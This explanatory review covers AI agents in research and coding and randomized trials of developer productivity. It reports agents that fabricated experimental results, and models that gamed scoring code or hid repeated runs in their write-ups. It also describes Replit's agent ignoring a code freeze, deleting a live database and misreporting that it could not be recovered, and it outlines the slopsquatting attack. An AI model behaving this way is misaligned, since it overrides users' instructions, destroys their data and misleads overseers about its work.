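The agents of 2025 often went badly wrong on tasks without a fixed score. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 topics from workshops at machine-learning conferences and built an agent that could turn a topic into a finished paper. It proposed an idea, looked for related work, wrote a plan, ran experiments and wrote up the results. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did the experiments for ten of the topics.

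In eight of the ten, the results came from synthetic or placeholder data rather than the experiment the agent was supposed to run. In one case that Chen and colleagues traced through the logs, the agent's code failed and the agent generated simulated results instead. Agents did this even when their instructions told them not to fabricate anything. Some of the numbers looked wrong. One human reviewer pointed out that random sampling should have scored about 0.5, but the paper gave 0.65.

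With only ten tasks, a result of eight out of ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Some of the ideas may also have been impossible to test with the four graphics cards available, which would explain the failed experiments but not why the papers presented invented numbers as findings.

AI judges gave the agents' research ideas about 8 out of 10 on average, whereas finished papers scored less than 5. The high scores may overstate how well the agents chose questions, because an idea is easier to praise before anyone has tried it. Reviewers of the finished papers complained that many simply combined existing methods without saying what problem the combination solved.

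There is also some reason to doubt the AI judges. Chen and colleagues found that the judges' scores differed from human reviewers' scores about as much as two humans' scores differed from each other. But the two AI judges disagreed about whether Chen and colleagues' own agent was better than AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0 and the other agent 2.2, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them 3.5 and 5.7. Averaging the two judges' scores hides this disagreement, because the agents come out almost equal, at 4.25 and 3.95.

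Almost all of AI Scientist-v2's papers in this test contained faked results and described methods that the code did not implement. Yet the same system had written a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 conference workshop. Its developers withdrew that paper, as agreed beforehand. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, warn against reading much into such successes. Reviewers don't check every technical detail, and a developer can submit many cheap papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

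### Invented sources and real sources that don't fit

Research assistants also make citation errors. A cited source may not exist, which a reader can usually discover by searching for the title. A source may also exist but not support the claim, and to check this the reader has to open it and find the relevant passage. Software that only checks whether sources exist will miss the second kind of error.

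Language models often invented sources in 2024. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed citations from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest the missing references. Only 64–68% of the suggested references were real. The real ones tended to be famous papers, with a median of 1,326 more citations than the papers originally cited.

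Adding web search did not eliminate made-up citations. Chen and colleagues' agent used a search model to find related work, but five of its ten papers cited at least one source that did not exist. The human annotators may have missed other made-up sources, because they looked only at evidence that an AI judge had already flagged. They also did not check whether the real sources supported the text.

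By 2026 some research agents rarely invented sources, but they could still cite irrelevant ones. *BizSage* (2026) reports an audit in which InternAgent-1.5 invented only five references and EvoScientist only two, but about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's valid citations came from unrelated fields. The developers of a competing system ran the audit, so they had an interest in the result; their own system had no invented references among its 894. They checked whether each source was on topic, but not whether it supported the sentence that cited it.

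Invented citations are hard to count accurately. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of survey papers about language models were fabricated. A later check against the papers' source files lowered the rate to about 0.14% for 50 surveys. Most of the apparent fabrications were errors in extracting and classifying the citations. The few real ones combined parts of genuine references into publications that did not exist. This is a reason for caution about very large totals, such as the estimate, cited in *MuninAI* (2026), of about 146,000 invented citations in 2025 preprints and journals.

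Automatic detectors of fake citations can do well on a benchmark and poorly outside it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's score for spotting fakes fell from 96% on generated examples to 33% on real cases. Researchers can't be relied on to catch the fakes that detectors miss. In one survey, 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, but 42% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them.

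### Inventing a method and answering open questions

Newer agents rarely get stuck on the engineering, so recent studies could test their judgment more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to have models rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced the method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and was told to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

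Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from lucky variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking, or gaming the test, but are unsure how much was deliberate. Whether or not it was deliberate, a person would have to check every result, which reduces the time the agent saves.

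Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but this helped them less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also started to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so having a good idea was not the only obstacle.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open task, which was to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

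The agent did all the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Its first ideas were also similar to those of the human authors.

But both papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had dropped its most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small datasets, which could not have shown whether the ideas worked. In the personas project, it had planned up to 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the second project, it tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which one reviewer called a "huge leap". It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

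The agent's AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agent responded mostly by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, when it should have reconsidered the experiment. The reviewers mixed serious criticisms with minor ones, and the agent treated them as about equally important. It is still unclear whether the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

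Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agent gave up attractive claims when the data contradicted them, possibly because it had no single number to maximize. But the two studies also used different models, and both were small. The human reviewers in the Kirgis study knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex had nearly all the same failures.

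In both studies people still chose the question, and there is less evidence on whether agents could do that themselves. Anthropic has tested Claude models on a smaller decision, which is what to try next during an investigation. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed the models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, these figures do not show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers.

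Epoch AI has also tested models on several kinds of task from its own work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average across all the tasks. At the end of November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI safety body, described AI systems as proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

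## Documented errors: invented packages, security flaws and damaging actions

Many of the faults described so far, such as patches that pass their tests but a maintainer would not merge, mainly waste reviewers' time. Coding assistants also made errors that could do more harm. They recommended software packages that did not exist, wrote code that attackers could exploit and, in a few reported cases, deleted people's data. Some models cheated on the tests meant to catch bad code. Researchers have since repeated two of the main measurements. In 2026, leading models invented packages about as often as the commercial models of 2024, and the share of insecure code in one large audit had hardly changed.

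### Packages that do not exist

Programmers use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. They install them by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A language model writes a package's name by producing likely text, so it can write a plausible name that nobody has registered.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent packages. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and prompts based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected the names in any install commands, asked each model which packages its code needed, and checked the names against the package registries' lists. On average, commercial models, all of them OpenAI's, invented 5.2% of the packages they named,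 and open-source models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Usually an invented package is a nuisance. The install fails, and the programmer or agent looks for the right one. It becomes dangerous when an attacker gets to the name first, in what security researchers call slopsquatting:

1. The attacker asks a model many coding questions and notes which of the suggested packages do not exist.
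2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names. An email address is enough to sign up, and PyPI and npm do not vet new packages before they appear.
3. A programmer asks the model a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package. The attacker's code then runs on the programmer's computer.

The attack depends on a model inventing the same package name more than once, which models often did. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. Checking that a package exists does not protect a user once an attacker has registered the name.

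Bar Lanyado, a researcher, published a harmless package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had repeatedly suggested installing even though it was not the real package's name. It received 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The total does not show how many of those downloads began with a model's suggestion.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the 2024 prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the group, fell within that range, so the best open models had caught up. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took package names from the models' answers, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for a list. Churilov's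 own earlier figures were about a quarter higher, mostly because Churilov had counted some correct code as an error. In Python, the name a program uses to import a package can differ from the name used to install it.

Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages, and all of them invented packages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of its packages overall and 49% of its Rust packages.

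Attackers seem to have used few of the invented names so far. Of 2,282 in Churilov's data, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed as malicious. Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. Such an agent could avoid unregistered names but might still install a malicious package registered under an invented name.

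### Working code with security holes

Code can work and still be unsafe. If a shop's website inserts customers' reviews into the page exactly as typed, an attacker can submit a review containing a small program that runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. This attack is called cross-site scripting. The usual defence is to convert certain characters so that the browser shows the review as plain text. Ordinary reviews display correctly with or without this step, so an ordinary test won't detect that it is missing. Models learn from public code, which contains many unsafe examples.

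Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks for its 2025 report, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks*. According to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, Veracode replaced part of existing functions with comments describing what the finished code should do, and the models had to write the missing code. In 45% of cases, their code contained a known type of security flaw. They failed to guard against cross-site scripting in 86% of the relevant cases, and large models did no better than small ones.

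The 45% applies only to the tasks Veracode chose, which could be completed safely or unsafely. It is not the share of all AI-written code that is insecure, because much everyday code, such as a function that sorts a list, offers few chances to create a security hole. Veracode also sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming results.

The audit also doesn't show whether programmers would have done better on the same tasks. Some evidence on this comes from research on older assistants, cited by Spracklen and colleagues, in which people wrote less secure code with AI help and had a false sense of security about it.

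Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found security flaws in the code for about 44% of tasks. The average pass rate was 56%, up from 55% a year earlier, but that average covers more than 100 models tested over four years, so the 11 new ones could hardly have changed it. Veracode reported that GPT-5.5 did best of the 11, passing 68% of the tasks, while six passed only 50–53%. Most of the new models were therefore slightly worse than the average, even though models had become far better at writing code that works.

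### The deleted database at Replit

Replit's agent lets users build apps by "vibe coding", which means describing what they want in plain language and leaving most of the programming to the AI. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent more than 100 hours building an app with the agent.

According to SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but it kept changing code. On about the ninth day, it ran a database query that returned nothing, then ran commands that deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 executive records and nearly 1,200 company profiles.

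The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The Stack pointed out that Replit's user guide already described rollbacks, including their coverage of database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that the experience had taught them to challenge such claims from an agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the live database and said this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which may be why it was wrong about the rollback.

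In its messages, the agent attributed the deletion to panic. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of an error without any record of what caused it. The setup explains the deletion better. Replit used one database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin had not realised, and the freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, so nothing in the software prevented the agent from running the command.

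Replit responded by separating its development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent works on a development copy, so its changes do not directly alter live data. Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed both measures but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Parts of this account come only from Lemkin, who did not publish the full prompts or the complete sequence of events. Masad confirmed the deletion, but not every detail of what came before it. The Stack questioned whether a quickly built test project should be called "production" at all.

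Days later, another user reported that Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, had deleted their files, according to Vanlightly. Two reports so close together might point to a common problem, or people might be more likely to post about lost data than about sessions where nothing went wrong. Even a fully documented case could not show how often agents damage live data. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many agents had similar access and how many of them caused damage. People also delete databases by accident, so to find out whether a human programmer would have been safer, researchers would have to give people and agents the same work and the same access.

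### Gaming the tests

Developers train models partly by rewarding attempts that pass an automatic check. A model that passes the check without doing the work gets the same reward as one that does the work, so training can teach it to look for shortcuts, a behavior called test gaming or reward hacking.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described many cases of reward hacking, most of them from OpenAI's o3. In some runs the model altered the code that scored it, and in others it found the stored answer and returned it as its own. METR saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1.

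How often o3 gamed the scoring depended greatly on the task. An early version did so in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of the task collections behind METR's time horizons. On the research tasks of RE-Bench the rate was more than 43 times higher, or roughly 30%, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that this was partly because the RE-Bench agents could see the whole scoring function. The true rates may be higher, since METR looked for such runs in two ways and found some with each that it missed with the other.

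The model had not always misunderstood the task. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with work that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although the scenario was somewhat contrived.

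Unlike the Replit case, this one has a human comparison. METR paid people more for better scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in this way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

OpenAI helped METR check o3's hidden reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. METR built an automatic detector, and OpenAI ran it on a sample of METR's past queries. The cases the detector flagged did contain reasoning about gaming the task. OpenAI has also found that training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

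METR considered the gaming of tasks by agents in 2025 fairly harmless in itself, because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. In its 2026 tests, METR still found agents that gamed tasks after being told not to, Futurism reported.

### How small errors add up

Agents often take dozens of steps to finish a task, so even rare errors matter. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance that all 50 steps succeed is

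0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 61%. For 100 steps it is 37%. More generally, if p is the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps H that an agent can complete with an overall success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step can allow much longer tasks.

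Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. The rule assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

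Steps are not independent when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If a test fails after step 12, for example, the agent may spend step 13 fixing the fault. Suppose it repairs four out of five mistakes before they do any harm. The share of steps that leave a lasting error then falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90%. Repair works best for errors that are easy to detect, such as a missing package, which produces an error message; a security hole may produce none. An unnoticed mistake can also make later steps worse, for instance if the agent misreads the bug report and bases the rest of its work on that misreading.

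METR's staff read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while an older GPT-4 model tended to repeat the action that had failed.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that the failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on, for every model. This pattern can arise even if agents don't get better at repairing their errors as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 90%. The average success rate is 63% for tasks of 10 steps. If the failure rate were constant across all tasks, average success would drop to about 10% at 50 steps. The actual average is 31%, because the agent still completes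 many of the easy tasks, so its failure rate seems to fall even though it stays constant within each task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves like METR's cannot show whether agents become more or less reliable during a task. It also reports four experiments in which two open models were asked for the same first steps as part of either a short task or one twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did those steps less accurately in the longer task, largely because its prompt contained longer lists. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on short tasks may therefore do worse on the same steps in a long one, even before mistakes build up.

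## Randomized trials in companies and on set tasks

Randomized trials assign developers to work with or without AI by chance, to measure how much time it saves them. Without random assignment, comparing developers who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because keen or skilled programmers may adopt new tools sooner and would have produced more anyway. Tests of an assistant working alone do not measure how much time it saves the person using it.

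The trials that shaped expectations before 2025 mostly found gains, including 56% less time on a small exercise and about 26% more completed tasks in ordinary company work. They tested autocomplete and other early tools, not agents, and most of their estimates were imprecise. Two later experiments tested for harms that might appear after the work was done. One found no clear sign that AI-assisted code was harder for other developers to extend, while the other found that people who used AI with an unfamiliar library learned less about it.

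### A small web server

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release, and randomly gave 45 of them access to it. Participants had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request as text and returned the right reply, such as a file's contents or an error if the file did not exist. The server did not have to handle real network traffic. Participants could see the twelve tests their code had to pass, and they earned more for finishing faster, up to $160.

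Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161, so the Copilot group needed 56% less time (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%). Participants in both groups guessed a productivity gain of only about 35%.

The averages leave out the 25 people who did not finish. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but the finishers in each group may not have been. If Copilot helped some slow programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would have raised the Copilot group's average and hidden part of the time saved. But completion rates differed by only about seven percentage points, so this probably had little effect.

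The choice of task matters more. Public code contains many small web servers, so Copilot's model had very likely seen close equivalents in training. The instructions were complete, there was almost no existing code to understand, and nobody reviewed the results for quality. Three of the four authors also worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot. A McKinsey experiment on more than forty of its own developers found savings of a similar size. But according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, every later study of a broader population reported a lower figure than GitHub's.

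### A set task at Google

For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues wanted a task closer to company work. In the summer of 2024 they gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished code change of ten files and 474 lines, written mostly by someone else. The engineers had to turn it into a service that recorded messages from a fictional product, then update the tests and get them to pass. Half could use three AI features in Google's code editor: autocomplete, a tool that adjusts pasted code to fit the code around it, and a box for requesting changes in plain English.

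Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The usually quoted figure of 21% comes from a model that adjusts for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it includes no effect (p = 0.086). A simpler comparison without the adjustments was statistically significant (p = 0.038). The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the features helped, but weak evidence of how much. Google was also testing its own tools, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the work.

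### Three companies and 4,867 developers

Set tasks leave out most of a developer's job. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three experiments in which developers did their normal work, and counted the pull requests they completed each week. The developers' employers had run the experiments to decide whether to adopt Copilot, which was then still an autocomplete tool.

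Each company randomized access differently:

- Microsoft began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States. It drew lots for some individually and for others by team, and emailed about half of them an invitation to sign up.
- Accenture, a consulting firm, began in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. About 61% got access, along with training and encouragement from their managers.
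- The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, gave Copilot to all 3,054 developers in autumn 2023 but randomized the date, so some teams got it six weeks before others.

Only 8.5% of the invited group at Microsoft signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company opened Copilot to everyone because developers in the control group were asking for it. Comparing everyone who was invited with everyone who was not would therefore mostly compare two groups of non-users.

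Comparing only the users would bring back the problem of keen adopters. Cui and colleagues instead scaled up the effect of the offer:

effect on users = effect of the offer / difference in take-up

Suppose half of the invited developers use Copilot, none of the uninvited do, and the invited group completes 10% more tasks. If the invitation had no effect on those who ignored it, the users must have gained 20%. This estimate applies only to developers who used Copilot because they were invited, and others might gain more or less.

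Low take-up also makes the estimated effect on users more uncertain. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the invited group completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Cui and colleagues report in their appendix that the corresponding estimate for users was 22%, with a standard error of 22 points. The ratio of the two estimates implies that take-up differed between the groups by about 18 percentage points on average. For their main estimates, they used a longer period and gave more weight to weeks when take-up differed most.

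| Company | Developers analysed | Increase in pull requests among users | Standard error | Approximate weight in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 100% |

The combined figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, which is good evidence of a gain, but one that could be modest or very large. The total of 4,867 developers makes the result look more precise than it is. Cui and colleagues weighted each company by the precision of its estimate, so the manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only about 6% of the weight in the combined figure. Pull requests are also a noisy measure, since developers at Microsoft completed none in almost two-thirds of the weeks.

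Accenture had started an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimated effect was 39% fewer pull requests, but the standard error was 37 points and the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including this fourth experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%. Cui and colleagues disclose the abandoned trial, but they did not register an analysis plan before the experiments, which leaves more room for choices that happen to favour a result.

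Cui and colleagues also estimated Copilot's effect without randomization, by following how developers' output changed as they adopted it. This method gave 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture, compared with randomized estimates of 27% and 18%. Some of the difference is surely chance, but it suggests that studies of voluntary adoption can err in either direction.

Peng and colleagues' result is further from this one than 56% and 26% suggest. Finishing in 56% less time means completing about 126% more tasks per hour. However, developers also spend time in meetings, reviewing code and working out what to build. If Copilot cut coding time by 56% and coding took up 37% of the week, the number of completed tasks would rise by a factor of

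1 / (1 − 0.37 × 0.56) ≈ 1.26

or 26%. Nobody measured the 37% in these experiments, but a large saving on an exercise can easily become a much smaller one at work.

It is harder to tell how much the extra pull requests were worth, since smaller pieces of work or changes that few users want would also raise the count. At Microsoft, the share of pull requests that reviewers approved rose by about 10% after developers adopted Copilot, which is some evidence against a drop in quality. At Accenture, however, developers compiled their code almost twice as often but the success rate fell by 17%, perhaps because they were accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked.

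### Whether other developers can extend the code

A reviewer may approve code that later proves hard to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how easily code could be changed by having one developer build on another's work. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Borg and colleagues measured how long the second phase's work took, how much of the finished code the tests covered, how productive the participants felt, and the code's score on CodeHealth, a measure that penalizes features known to make code hard to follow.

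They found no significant difference between code written with AI and code written without it. Any advantage from the earlier use of AI was at most small and very uncertain.

Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. A small sample can hide even large effects. Borg and colleagues note that in the randomized part of *Dear Diary* (2024), a workplace trial of Copilot, usage records from 51 developers showed no statistically significant changes, although most of the estimated effects were medium or large.

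A subtler problem is that Borg and colleagues randomized who received which code, but not who had used AI to write it. To keep people from breaking the rules, they let those who already preferred AI use it. This group included more Java beginners and fewer advanced programmers. The analysis adjusts for Java skill, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Such differences could also have affected the first-phase result that AI users took 31% less time at the median, which is not a randomized estimate.

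Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, where each went through a single round of changes. So the study offers some reassurance about working code that a person wrote with an early assistant. It did not test code from agents, whose patches maintainers often rejected in METR's review, or the effects of such code accumulating for years.

### Differences by experience

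The evidence that less experienced developers gain most is fairly weak, although these trials are often summarized that way. The *Management Science* version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* lists this claim among the findings in its abstract.

At Microsoft, Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 39% among developers with shorter service at the company and 13% among those with longer service. The estimates by seniority were 40% for junior staff and 7% for senior staff. Both gaps are large, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.13). The cutoff for longer service was somewhere between two and four years at Microsoft, so a programmer with decades of experience elsewhere could fall in the shorter-service group.

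The evidence is clearer that newer staff used Copilot more. By the end of the period, 82% of developers with shorter tenure had adopted it, compared with 72% of the rest, and the newer developers were also more likely to keep using it. A company that offers Copilot to everyone may therefore see more improvement among newer staff, even if the tool helps every user equally.

The set tasks gave mixed results on whether less experienced developers gain more from AI. Less experienced freelancers seemed to gain more in Peng and colleagues' trial, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). Borg and colleagues summarise an experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants finished Python exercises 42% faster with Copilot, and those less proficient in Python benefited most. The estimate at Google suggested that senior engineers gained more, but it was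 too uncertain (p = 0.71) to be much evidence either way. Paradis and colleagues suggest that the AI could not yet make up for missing skill on a complex task. This would fit a task that relied on Google's internal systems, whereas general knowledge of a programming language would help more with a short exercise. Experience with a particular project may also matter, since the developers whom METR found to be slower with AI were working on projects they knew.

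### Learning a new library

If newer developers rely on assistants more, they may also miss practice they need. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

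The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) and was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an assistant's work. The group without AI also got more practice at this during the tasks, running into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

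The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the time limit may have reduced the measured time saving. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Such results depend heavily on the comparison group. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI users were significantly faster, largely because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study, and most of the advantage disappeared. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin eventually moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recordings.

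Those recordings showed people using the assistant in very different ways. Four participants who had it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but scored only 39%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. Four who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable participants may have asked better questions.

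The quiz came right after the tasks, and nobody needed Trio for their job, so it is unclear whether the gap would last or whether someone who needed the library would catch up. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

Other experiments on learning found conflicting overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later performance, mainly among those who had asked for solutions. Asking for explanations may well protect learning, but participants in all of these experiments chose what to ask.

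## The METR trial that found experienced developers slower with AI

In July 2025 METR published a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still believed it had. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

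The result is reasonable evidence about skilled people working on large projects they know well, with the tools of early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about other programmers, and it predates the agents that spread later that year. METR began a follow-up in August 2025, and its estimates suggested that AI saved time. But by then many developers did not want to work without AI, even for half of their tasks, so METR decided it could not trust the estimates.

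### Real tasks and a coin flip

Earlier trials had mostly found gains, but they either used set exercises or measured output with counts, such as the number of pull requests, which developers can raise by splitting up their work. Becker and colleagues wanted to study real work using a measure that AI could not inflate this way, so they had developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

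They recruited 16 developers, each of whom had worked on their project for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits to it. The projects included scikit-learn, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language, and jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. On average they were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and the work went like this:

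1. The developer listed bugs, features and other jobs that the project needed anyway, splitting large ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. If so, the developer could choose any AI tool, or none. If not, all generative AI was off limits, including autocomplete that ran on a language model. Search engines were still allowed.
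5. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually recording the screen, then submitted each one as a pull request and made whatever changes the reviewer asked for.
6. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

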